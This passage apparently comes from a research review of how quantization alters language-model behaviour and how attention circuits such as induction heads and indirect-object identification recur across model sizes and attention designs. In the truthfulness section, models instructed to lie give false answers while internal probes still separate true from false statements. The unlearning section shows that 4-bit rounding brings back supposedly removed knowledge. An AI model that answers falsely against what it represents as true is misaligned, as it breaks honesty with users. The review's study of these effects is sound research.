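Developers can easily miss a change in one trait if they check only average scores. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or the reverse.

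Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer can change and still be wrong, while any change to a right answer is a loss. This is because wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead in probability over the next option, so a small disturbance overturns them more easily. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that this lead averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

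Suppose a model with those rates gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, and 40% of the wrong answers that change become right. It then loses about 32 right answers and gains 18, so accuracy falls by only 1.4 points even though 50 answers have switched between right and wrong.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied the same effect one token at a time, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and the study measured how often the most likely next token changed. This rate was close to the total variation between the two models' predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The median ratio between the two measures was 1.05, though the match was worse on code for two models.

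Compression reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can make the number of changed tokens look smaller than it is. For small shifts in the logits, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, while the number of changed tokens grows in proportion to it. A copy with a hundredth of another's divergence therefore still changes about a tenth as many tokens.

Felicio also found that compression narrowed the gap between the leading token and its runner-up about as often as it widened it, and that most methods disturbed these close calls much as random noise would. This fits the panda result. The total number of changed decisions depends mainly on how far the predictions move overall, while the pattern of errors can determine whether a particular trait strengthens or weakens. In Kaya's 8-bit models, for example, the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for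 3 to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly.

### Truthfulness

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested whether quantized models could judge if statements were true. On simple statements, such as which country a city is in, Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.2% at 16 bits, 95.1% with 4-bit AWQ and 96.8% with 4-bit GPTQ. As with the panda preference, the choice of quantizer could matter more than the number of bits. When two statements were joined by "and", AWQ lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 91.8% to 73.7%, while GPTQ raised it to 93.4%.

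Losses were small but consistent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On its strictest multiple-choice measure, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 38.6% to about 36% at 4 bits and to 31 or 32% at 2 bits.

Fu and colleagues then instructed the models to lie. Many gave false answers, yet probes on Llama-3.1-8B still separated true statements from false ones with nearly 100% accuracy in the upper layers. Accuracy was almost the same at 16 bits and with 4-bit AWQ. The 16-bit models also followed the instructions to lie, though Fu and colleagues conclude that quantization makes models more susceptible to them. The experiment shows that a model can represent the truth and still answer falsely at either precision. Fu and colleagues seem to have fitted new probes to each version rather than testing the 16-bit probes on the 4-bit model.

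### Forgotten knowledge that returns

Quantization can also reverse a change that developers made on purpose. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on news articles and novels. Models trained with unlearning methods that also protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at 16 bits, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same result as plain rounding. A later paper, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), reports a rise in retained knowledge from about 13% to 54% on the news articles.

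A comparison with models never trained on the targeted text suggests that unlearning hid the knowledge instead of removing it. Rounding the never-trained models to four bits changed their scores on questions about that text only slightly, from 33.1 to 36.0 for the news articles and from 28.9 to 24.1 for the novels.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of knowledge to small weight changes. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to protect other abilities, so most weights round to the same 4-bit level as they did before unlearning. At 8 bits the levels are sixteen times closer together, so more of the change survives. Making larger changes in selected parts of the model reduced the return of knowledge but sometimes greatly weakened other abilities.

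This explanation may be incomplete. The panda students' weights also changed very little, yet the change survived 4-bit rounding on average, because the few weights that crossed a rounding boundary moved by a full step. The 2026 paper instead treats rounding as a disturbance whose effect depends on how steeply the unlearning loss rises around the trained weights. In that case, the noise from rounding could undo the forgetting even if the weight change survived. Applying Masud and Shefa's weight measure to an unlearned model would help distinguish the two explanations.

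## The same circuits at different sizes: Pythia, GPT-2 and Chinchilla

Attention heads in models of different sizes do not pair up one to one, so a circuit can recur in two senses. The larger model may use the same algorithm, solving the task through the same steps. It may also have matching components, such as the same kinds of heads in similar numbers and places. The evidence for the same algorithm is much stronger than the evidence for the same components.

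The best-known studies date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly cover small models. They rely on two reference circuits.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues repeated text by using information from an earlier head about which token came before each position. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the earlier head stores in the vector for "sat" that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "sat" and copies it, raising its logit.

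*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, memorized phrases can't explain the behavior. The definition mentions no layer or position, so researchers can apply it to a model of any size.

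Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They proposed that induction heads produce most of this in-context learning at every size. Ablation gave them strong causal evidence in small models without MLPs, but their evidence in large models was correlational. They argued that the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same, since many measurements change smoothly with size.

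Later ablations in larger models only partly support that argument. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They ablated each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then measured accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. Both kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, but function-vector heads mattered more as models grew. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place.

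Induction heads appear at every size, but their importance for learning from examples varies with size. Studies disagree about that importance partly because they measure it differently. Olsson and colleagues compared the prediction loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size.

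### Indirect object identification

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, does this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads supply the same information by another route.
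2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and change the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Those later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The researchers found it by path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a changed activation reach only chosen later components. This separates a head's direct effect on another component from its effects through the rest of the network.

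Some heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the correct name. Others, called backup name movers, take over only when a researcher disables the regular name movers. Gupta and colleagues also saw this kind of compensation when they rounded the name-finding heads of Pythia-410M. The GPT-2 circuit, which serves as the reference description, is itself incomplete, since it failed the most demanding tests of completeness.

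### Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used four tasks to look for the same circuits in Pythia, a family of open models that share an architecture and training data. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training.

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
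|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number from 33 to 99 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

To find a circuit, they treated attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. For each edge, they asked how much the answer would change if that edge carried the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. Testing each edge would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients using EAP-IG. They then kept the highest-scoring edges and searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the full model's performance.

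The same kinds of heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the models were learning IOI or just before. Successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday" and help with the greater-than task, emerged at about the same time as induction heads. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words already in the text, also appeared across model sizes but varied more in how quickly they developed and how strong they were.

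Tigges and colleagues checked three links in the IOI algorithm: from the name movers and copy-suppression heads to the output, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. At each link, they divided the effect of the known heads by the effect of all heads that could have acted there. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the known heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% at the output. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

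These figures are good evidence that the main steps recur, but other routes may also contribute, since unclassified heads could account for nearly half of the effect at some links. The test for the third link was also loose, because a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average, although the researchers also inspected its attention patterns.

The circuits' components differed between models. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small's circuit but helped in Pythia's, where they made the wrong name less likely. Heads also changed roles within a single model during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head faded late in training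 as another took over. Performance stayed steady throughout these changes. A head's position is therefore a poor guide to its role, even within one model.

Circuits also contained more nodes in larger models. The correlation between model size and average node count was 0.90 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.60 for pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so only the greater-than result is significant on its own. Tigges and colleagues suggest that in larger models more heads share the same role, rather than each head being more specialized. Ablating one name mover would then tend to do less damage in a larger model, even if name movers as a group were just as important.

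### When does a different circuit mean a different algorithm?

Newer work shows that overlap between circuits can mislead in both directions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the right continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but each also worked on the other kind of token. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

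Repeating the search on tokens of similar frequency also gave different circuits, so the search seems to pick one of many sets of edges that perform the same function. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests did find a difference in function. Low overlap therefore doesn't by itself show that two models use different algorithms.

The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the circuits two methods found for the same task overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits one of those methods found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Someone who used one method on a small model and the other on a large model could easily mistake the difference between methods for an effect of size.

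High performance can also hide differences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) rewrote standard tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or changing active to passive. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. The table shows how many pairs of versions had circuits that transferred, for IOI and for sequence completion, the task that induction heads perform.

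| Model | IOI: both directions | IOI: one direction | IOI: neither | Sequence completion: both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 of 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 of 3 |

Transfer in only one direction may mean that one circuit contains the other. But the IOI circuit describes some wordings better than others, so a comparison between sizes needs to use the same wording in every model. Sequence completion was much more robust, at least across the three versions tested.

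Within one model, researchers can settle whether two circuits are the same by running one on the other's inputs. A circuit from Pythia-160M cannot run inside Pythia-1.4B, so to compare sizes they have to compare the roles of attention heads, as Tigges and colleagues did, or test whether they can use the small model's circuit to predict something new about the larger one.

### Using the GPT-2 small circuit to repair GPT-2 medium

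Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made such a prediction in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found the same IOI steps in GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT-2 small. The main difference was a negative mover head that helped the model by attending only to the second "John" and lowering that name's logit, whereas the negative movers in GPT-2 small worked against the right answer.

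The next task was Colored Objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of the 32 heads in either (78%). Two random sets of that size from the model's 384 heads would share about two. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks, using other models and methods. The heads' roles are more informative. In both tasks, the model detected a repeated word and used it to direct the mover heads. In IOI, inhibition heads steered the mover heads away from the wrong name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads directed the mover heads to the object in the question, while the inhibition heads spread their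 attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal.

Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would improve if these heads acted as they do in IOI. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new errors. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

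Nobody could deploy this repair, because it required the researchers to specify which colours were wrong. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is better evidence, because changing them made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. An explanation from a smaller model therefore correctly predicted how heads in a larger one would interact, although the two models belong to the same family and are close in size.

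### Chinchilla: the methods scaled, the explanation only partly

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Smaller models in the same family did no better than chance when they had to choose a letter.

| Model size | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scoring the answer text |
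|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter. The researchers therefore studied that last step rather than factual recall.

Three standard methods still worked. Logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the final matrix to estimate its direct effect on the answer. It identified 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. The researchers then used attention patterns to help sort the heads into groups, and tested the components with activation patching. Copying the outputs of all 45 components from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the copied question.

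Content gatherer heads first bring information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. This helps the "correct letter" heads choose the right label, which they attend to from the end of the prompt and copy.

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads match on. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and suspected that these dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list". This explanation still held when they changed the punctuation or removed the prompt's introduction. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The heads apparently use both an item's position in the list and the familiar letters themselves. A test with the labels 1 to 4 was inconclusive because Chinchilla did badly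 on it.

The researchers also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The study shows that tools developed on small models can find a circuit in a large one, but not that a small model's circuit carries over, because the researchers worked out this circuit in Chinchilla itself. One suggestive link is that Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from this study for heads with a similar role in GPT-2 medium, a model about 200 times smaller.

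### Tests on larger models in 2025 and 2026

These studies are now old, and their models are far behind current ones. Kimi K3 has a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small alongside models of up to 8 billion parameters, but warns that the older model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms.

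In the widest recent comparison, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the smallest set of activation directions, rather than attention heads, that a model needs for a task. The six models range from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-32B and include Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For subject–verb agreement, one direction in the late layers was enough in every model. Removing it eliminated the models' preference for the correct verb form, and reversing it made them favour the wrong one. The models also ordered the same sentences similarly along this direction, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between families.

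IOI needed two sets of directions, one at the repeated name and one at the final token, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Reversing either set made the models choose the wrong name. Schiffman also fitted a linear map from the first set to the second. When the directions at the repeated name changed, a model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change at the final token. A map from a different model predicted 60% on average after the two models' activations were aligned, and about 0% when the alignment was shuffled.

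This result extends the evidence for a shared algorithm to a model with 32 billion parameters, though it comes from one preprint. Some of the similarity follows from the task, because the second "John" is the first place where a left-to-right model can detect the repetition, and the answer has to appear at the final token. The transfer of the map is stronger evidence, because the task doesn't determine how the model connects those two places. But the experiment doesn't identify the heads involved, so it doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-32B has S-inhibition heads and name movers.

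Other results are less encouraging for components. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models of about 1 billion parameters with different architectures used different circuits for the same tasks. If that holds at 70 billion parameters, each large model would need its own analysis. Tigges and colleagues studied one model family, so they could not have seen such differences. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares Pythia with Qwen2.5 to separate the effects of attention design and size.

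### What simple tasks can show about abilities only large models have

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that small models can learn, and every Pythia model except the weakest ended up performing about equally well. Since extra size brought no clear advantage, there was little reason to expect larger models to develop a different method. This choice of tasks therefore made finding the same algorithm at different sizes more likely. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may show different trends.

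An ability that seems to require a large model may also depend on training. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that smaller models in the Chinchilla family failed at multiple choice because their training data contained few such questions, not because the task is inherently hard. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to Chinchilla's MMLU score with about a ninth of the parameters, which supports this suspicion. Researchers could now look for correct letter heads in an 8-billion-parameter model and test whether the Chinchilla explanation holds there, and whether it also fails on random letters.

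When small models lack an ability, studying a simpler task can still suggest which components a larger model might use. Mover heads and content gatherers recurred in different tasks, so a researcher who knows how they behave can look for them in a larger model. That model may combine them differently or rely on them less, as larger models do with induction heads when learning from examples. A component's name can also be misleading. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" whose outputs resemble function vectors, which makes them closer to the heads that Yin and Steinhardt found important in larger models than to ordinary induction heads.

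All four Pythia tasks also end after one predicted word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that complex behaviour involves hard-to-isolate interactions across long stretches of generated text. A circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" is not direct evidence of how a model plans a proof or keeps to a goal over thousands of tokens.

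## Attention design against size: Pythia and Qwen2.5

All Pythia models share the same attention design, but many newer models use a different one. A 2026 preprint argues that attention design matters more for circuits than model size does.

### Grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h query heads and g key-value heads, each key-value head serves r = h/g query heads. Query head i then computes

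output(i) = softmax(Q(i)K(j)ᵀ / √d) V(j)

where j is the key-value head that its group shares and d is the length of a query vector.

Sharing is meant to make the model faster by shrinking the key-value cache, which the model has to load for each new token, by a factor of r. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted a large T5 language model to eight key-value heads per layer. Its time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while its average score fell only from 47.2 to 47.1.

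With this design, "removing a head" can mean two things. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains that setting output(i) to zero removes only one query head. Setting the shared values V(j) to zero silences every query head in the group. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads, so removing one key-value head disables half of the layer's query heads.

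### Counting the heads in a circuit

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed attention heads, starting with those ranked most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage on a task. The tasks were IOI, induction on random tokens, and factual recall. For factual recall, Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it could recall and on the facts that all three models in its family could recall.

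| Model | IOI | Induction | Recall, own facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer removals than the much smaller Pythia-1.4B on every task. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than parameter count. Most deployed frontier models share keys and values in some way, so if Venkatesh is right, they may be easier to analyze than their size suggests.

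The most important heads also changed location with size in the Qwen family. In the 0.5B model they were in layer 23, the last layer, for IOI and in layer 4 for factual recall. In the 1.5B and 7B models they were in layer 0 for both tasks. Removing the attention in layer 0 reduced factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, but by 97% and 93% in the larger two. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but with only one model below the transition and two above, the change could also be a difference between separately trained models.

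Some of the figures are doubtful. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results table lists one removal, but the text gives eight. Eight seems more likely, because removing both layers 0 and 4 reduced accuracy from a calculated 54% or so to 12.7%. That is a relative loss of roughly 77%, so removing one head could hardly cause an 80% loss. The paper also attributes the 97% and 93% losses to a single key-value head in one place and to all of layer 0's attention in another.

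Pythia-160M has only 144 attention heads, so a count of 135 means it kept more than a fifth of its factual accuracy until almost all of them were removed. Venkatesh also reports that the model has no measurable induction circuit. But Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found that its prediction loss fell from 24.6 to 7.3 when a block of random tokens repeated, which shows that it copies. Its loss on random tokens it hasn't seen before is far above the roughly 10.8 that uniform guessing would give, so Venkatesh's measure, which compares the model's loss with guessing, can miss real copying.

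The models also did surprisingly badly at IOI before any ablation. Pythia-1.4B's average logit gap between the right and wrong names was 0.41, which gives the right name a probability of only about 60% if those are the only two choices. Another study, using different prompts, measured a gap of 4.00 in Pythia-1B, or about 98%.

### One removal can cover seven heads

Much of the contrast between the families depends on what counts as one head. In each Qwen model, the five top-scoring query heads for IOI share one key-value head. In the 1.5B model, for example, they are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which share the second key-value head. Venkatesh explains that ablating a key-value head removes every query head that uses it, so a single ablation in Qwen disables six or seven query heads.

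When removals are counted in query heads, the IOI circuits are no more concentrated in Qwen than in Pythia, where two to five heads were enough. The induction result becomes unclear, because six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable from 6 to 36 query heads, depending on how many groups they touch, and Pythia-1.4B's count of 22 lies within that range. Only factual recall still shows a large difference, and even there four removals were enough in Pythia-6.9B on its own facts. A fairer test would remove six or seven heads at a time from one layer of Pythia.

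Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts for factual recall differed too, with Pythia given sentences to complete and Qwen given a question-and-answer format. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

There may be a way to get such a pair with less training. Ainslie and colleagues made their grouped model from an existing one by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then continuing training for 5% of the original number of steps. For a Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, that would be about 15 billion more. The control would be a copy of Pythia with standard attention and the same extra training.

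### Layer 0: a task circuit or general damage?

Layer 0 is the first to process the token embeddings, and every later layer builds on its output. Removing part of layer 0 may therefore make the model fail at every task.

Venkatesh's results fit this explanation. In both larger Qwen models, the same layer-0 group is the most important for IOI and for factual recall, two tasks with little in common. The same heads also dominate for both easy and hard facts. Venkatesh presents this stability as an advantage for safety monitoring, but a head would show the same stability if ablating it broke the whole model.

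As a control, Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle layers, which did no harm. This shows that the layer-0 group is important, but not that its role is specific to the task. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after removing the layer-0 group would be more informative.

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn. Most removals barely affected perplexity, but removing head 10 in layer 0 raised it from 5.47 to 7.27.

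Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the same head when looking for the heads that matter most for copying a repeated word sequence. Four of the top five were in layers 0 and 1, and none was among the five heads that Wang identified by their induction pattern. Removing one of Huang's top five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. Removing these heads appeared to damage copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078) and weakened further in a larger run (p = 0.27). A head can therefore pass a strict test of importance without being specific to the task.

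The kind of ablation also matters. Venkatesh's method sets values to zero, which can make a head look important when it only supplies a constant, as happened with LLaMA2-7B's massive activations. Wang avoids this by replacing each head's output with its average.

Qwen's layer-0 heads could still have a specific role, such as beginning to detect a repeated name, but the experiment doesn't separate that possibility from general damage.

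### Attention patterns and causal roles

Researchers often search for a known circuit in a new model by looking for heads with the expected attention pattern. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Yongzhong Xu tested whether the task depends on the heads found this way, using three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar data, which differs from Pythia's.

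Besides IOI and greater-than, Xu used two other tasks. In the successor task, the model continues a sequence such as days of the week. In variable binding, the model reads where two people live and then has to recall one person's city.

For each task, Xu selected small groups of heads by attention pattern and replaced their outputs with averages. For the main results, Xu compared the effect with that of replacing ten random sets of heads in the same layers. The table shows the group whose replacement hurt accuracy most and the change in percentage points.

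| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | No group had a clear effect on accuracy | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Heads selected as successor heads, −38 | Heads selected as successor heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, after excluding sinks, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

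All three models almost always preferred the right name in IOI, yet each depended most on a different kind of head. The 81-point drop for OLMo is less specific to the five removed heads than it looks, because all five were in layer 0, where removing five random heads caused an average drop of 58 points.

Pythia 1B gives the clearest evidence that an attention pattern can mislead. One of its heads attends about 20 times as much to the right name as to the wrong one, a sharper name-mover pattern than in any head of the other two models. But removing the five heads with the strongest name-mover patterns raised accuracy by 7 points.

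In variable binding, removing the five heads that best matched the expected pattern raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and all five attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one. When Xu excluded sinks and chose another five, removing them lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding sinks failed in OLMo, where some of the sink heads contributed to the task. Xu therefore recommends ablating the selected heads one at a time to see which help and which interfere.

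Tigges and colleagues had found that name movers and copy-suppression heads account for most of the direct effect on the output in Pythia models of similar size. The two results can be compatible, because they measured the direct path from a head to the output, whereas Xu removed heads and let the rest of the network compensate. Copy-suppression heads may also attend to the right name and then lower its logit, so a search based on attention could pick up heads with opposite effects.

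Redundancy can also hide a head's role. Removing Pythia's S-inhibition heads alone lowered performance by 33 points. Removing the name movers alone improved performance, but removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model rank the wrong name above the right one on average.

The measure of damage also affects the conclusion, because removing heads can shrink the logit gap while barely changing accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left IOI accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit gap between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. In OLMo, removing the heads that attend to the start year lowered greater-than accuracy by less than a point but cut the corresponding logit gap by about 2.

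Other experiments support the distinction between a head's attention pattern and its role. In Wang's tests on six models, removing the five heads with the strongest induction pattern reduced the benefit from repeated text by 3.6% to 63.7%. The reduction was only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, but it rose to 93.4% when Wang removed 47 heads, including those five, that appeared closely connected based on the model's weights. In Pythia-410M, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) eliminated induction completely only by removing all 11 heads with a clear induction pattern.

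Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads also typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction attention. Removing heads selected for their induction pattern can therefore remove some function-vector heads, and the researcher may mistakenly attribute the resulting drop in performance to induction.

An attention head's pattern and function can appear at different times in training. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports previous-token heads that had a sharp attention pattern at one checkpoint, though removing them had no measurable effect. In two dense models, heads that attend to the first token began to have an effect about 2 billion training tokens before that attention pattern formed.

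Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many circuits on previous-token heads, since OLMoE depended on them most in three of four tasks. The evidence comes from only one such model, and on the greater-than task the margin over the next group was only about one point. Each model was also trained only once. In an earlier experiment with six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model, different heads became induction heads in different runs, so some of the variation in the table could come from chance in training rather than architecture.

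### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

If the important heads have to be found again in every model, a small model might still help by suggesting where to look. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a mapping that does this:

1. A standard attribution method, which estimates importance from gradients, scores each attention head and MLP in the small model for a task. The scores form a row vector s.
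2. A matrix W turns them into one score for each component of the larger model, ŝ = sW. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, W has 528 rows and 700 columns.
3. A sigmoid function converts each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
4. The larger model runs on a corrupted prompt, with each component's activation set to m × (clean activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activation).
5. Training adjusts W so that the output matches the one for the clean prompt. A penalty on the average m prevents W from simply keeping every component.

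Training never uses a known circuit for the larger model, but it must run that model many times. The method therefore saves computation only if researchers reuse W for several tasks.

To evaluate a predicted circuit C, Shao and colleagues keep only its components intact and calculate

faithfulness = (P(C) − P(corrupted)) / (P(full) − P(corrupted))

where P is performance on the task. If the full model scores 90%, the corrupted one 10% and the circuit 50%, faithfulness is 0.5. They repeat this while keeping different shares of the top-ranked components, and report the area under the resulting curve. The area can exceed 1, because a circuit sometimes outperforms the full model.

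The method worked best from Llama-3 1B to 3B. Predicted circuits averaged 0.44 across six tasks left out of W's training, compared with 0.38 for circuits found by applying attribution directly to the 3B model. But direct attribution was a weak baseline, scoring only 0.25 to 0.28 on IOI and the two arithmetic tasks, close to the 0.25 that an untrained W scored on every task.

The next table gives the results for multiple-choice questions. Shao and colleagues divide the predicted circuit's score by the direct attribution score. This ratio includes credit for the 0.25 that an untrained W already achieves, so the last column subtracts the untrained score from both scores before dividing.

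| Models | Untrained W | Best predicted circuit | Direct attribution | Reported recovery | Recovery above untrained W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
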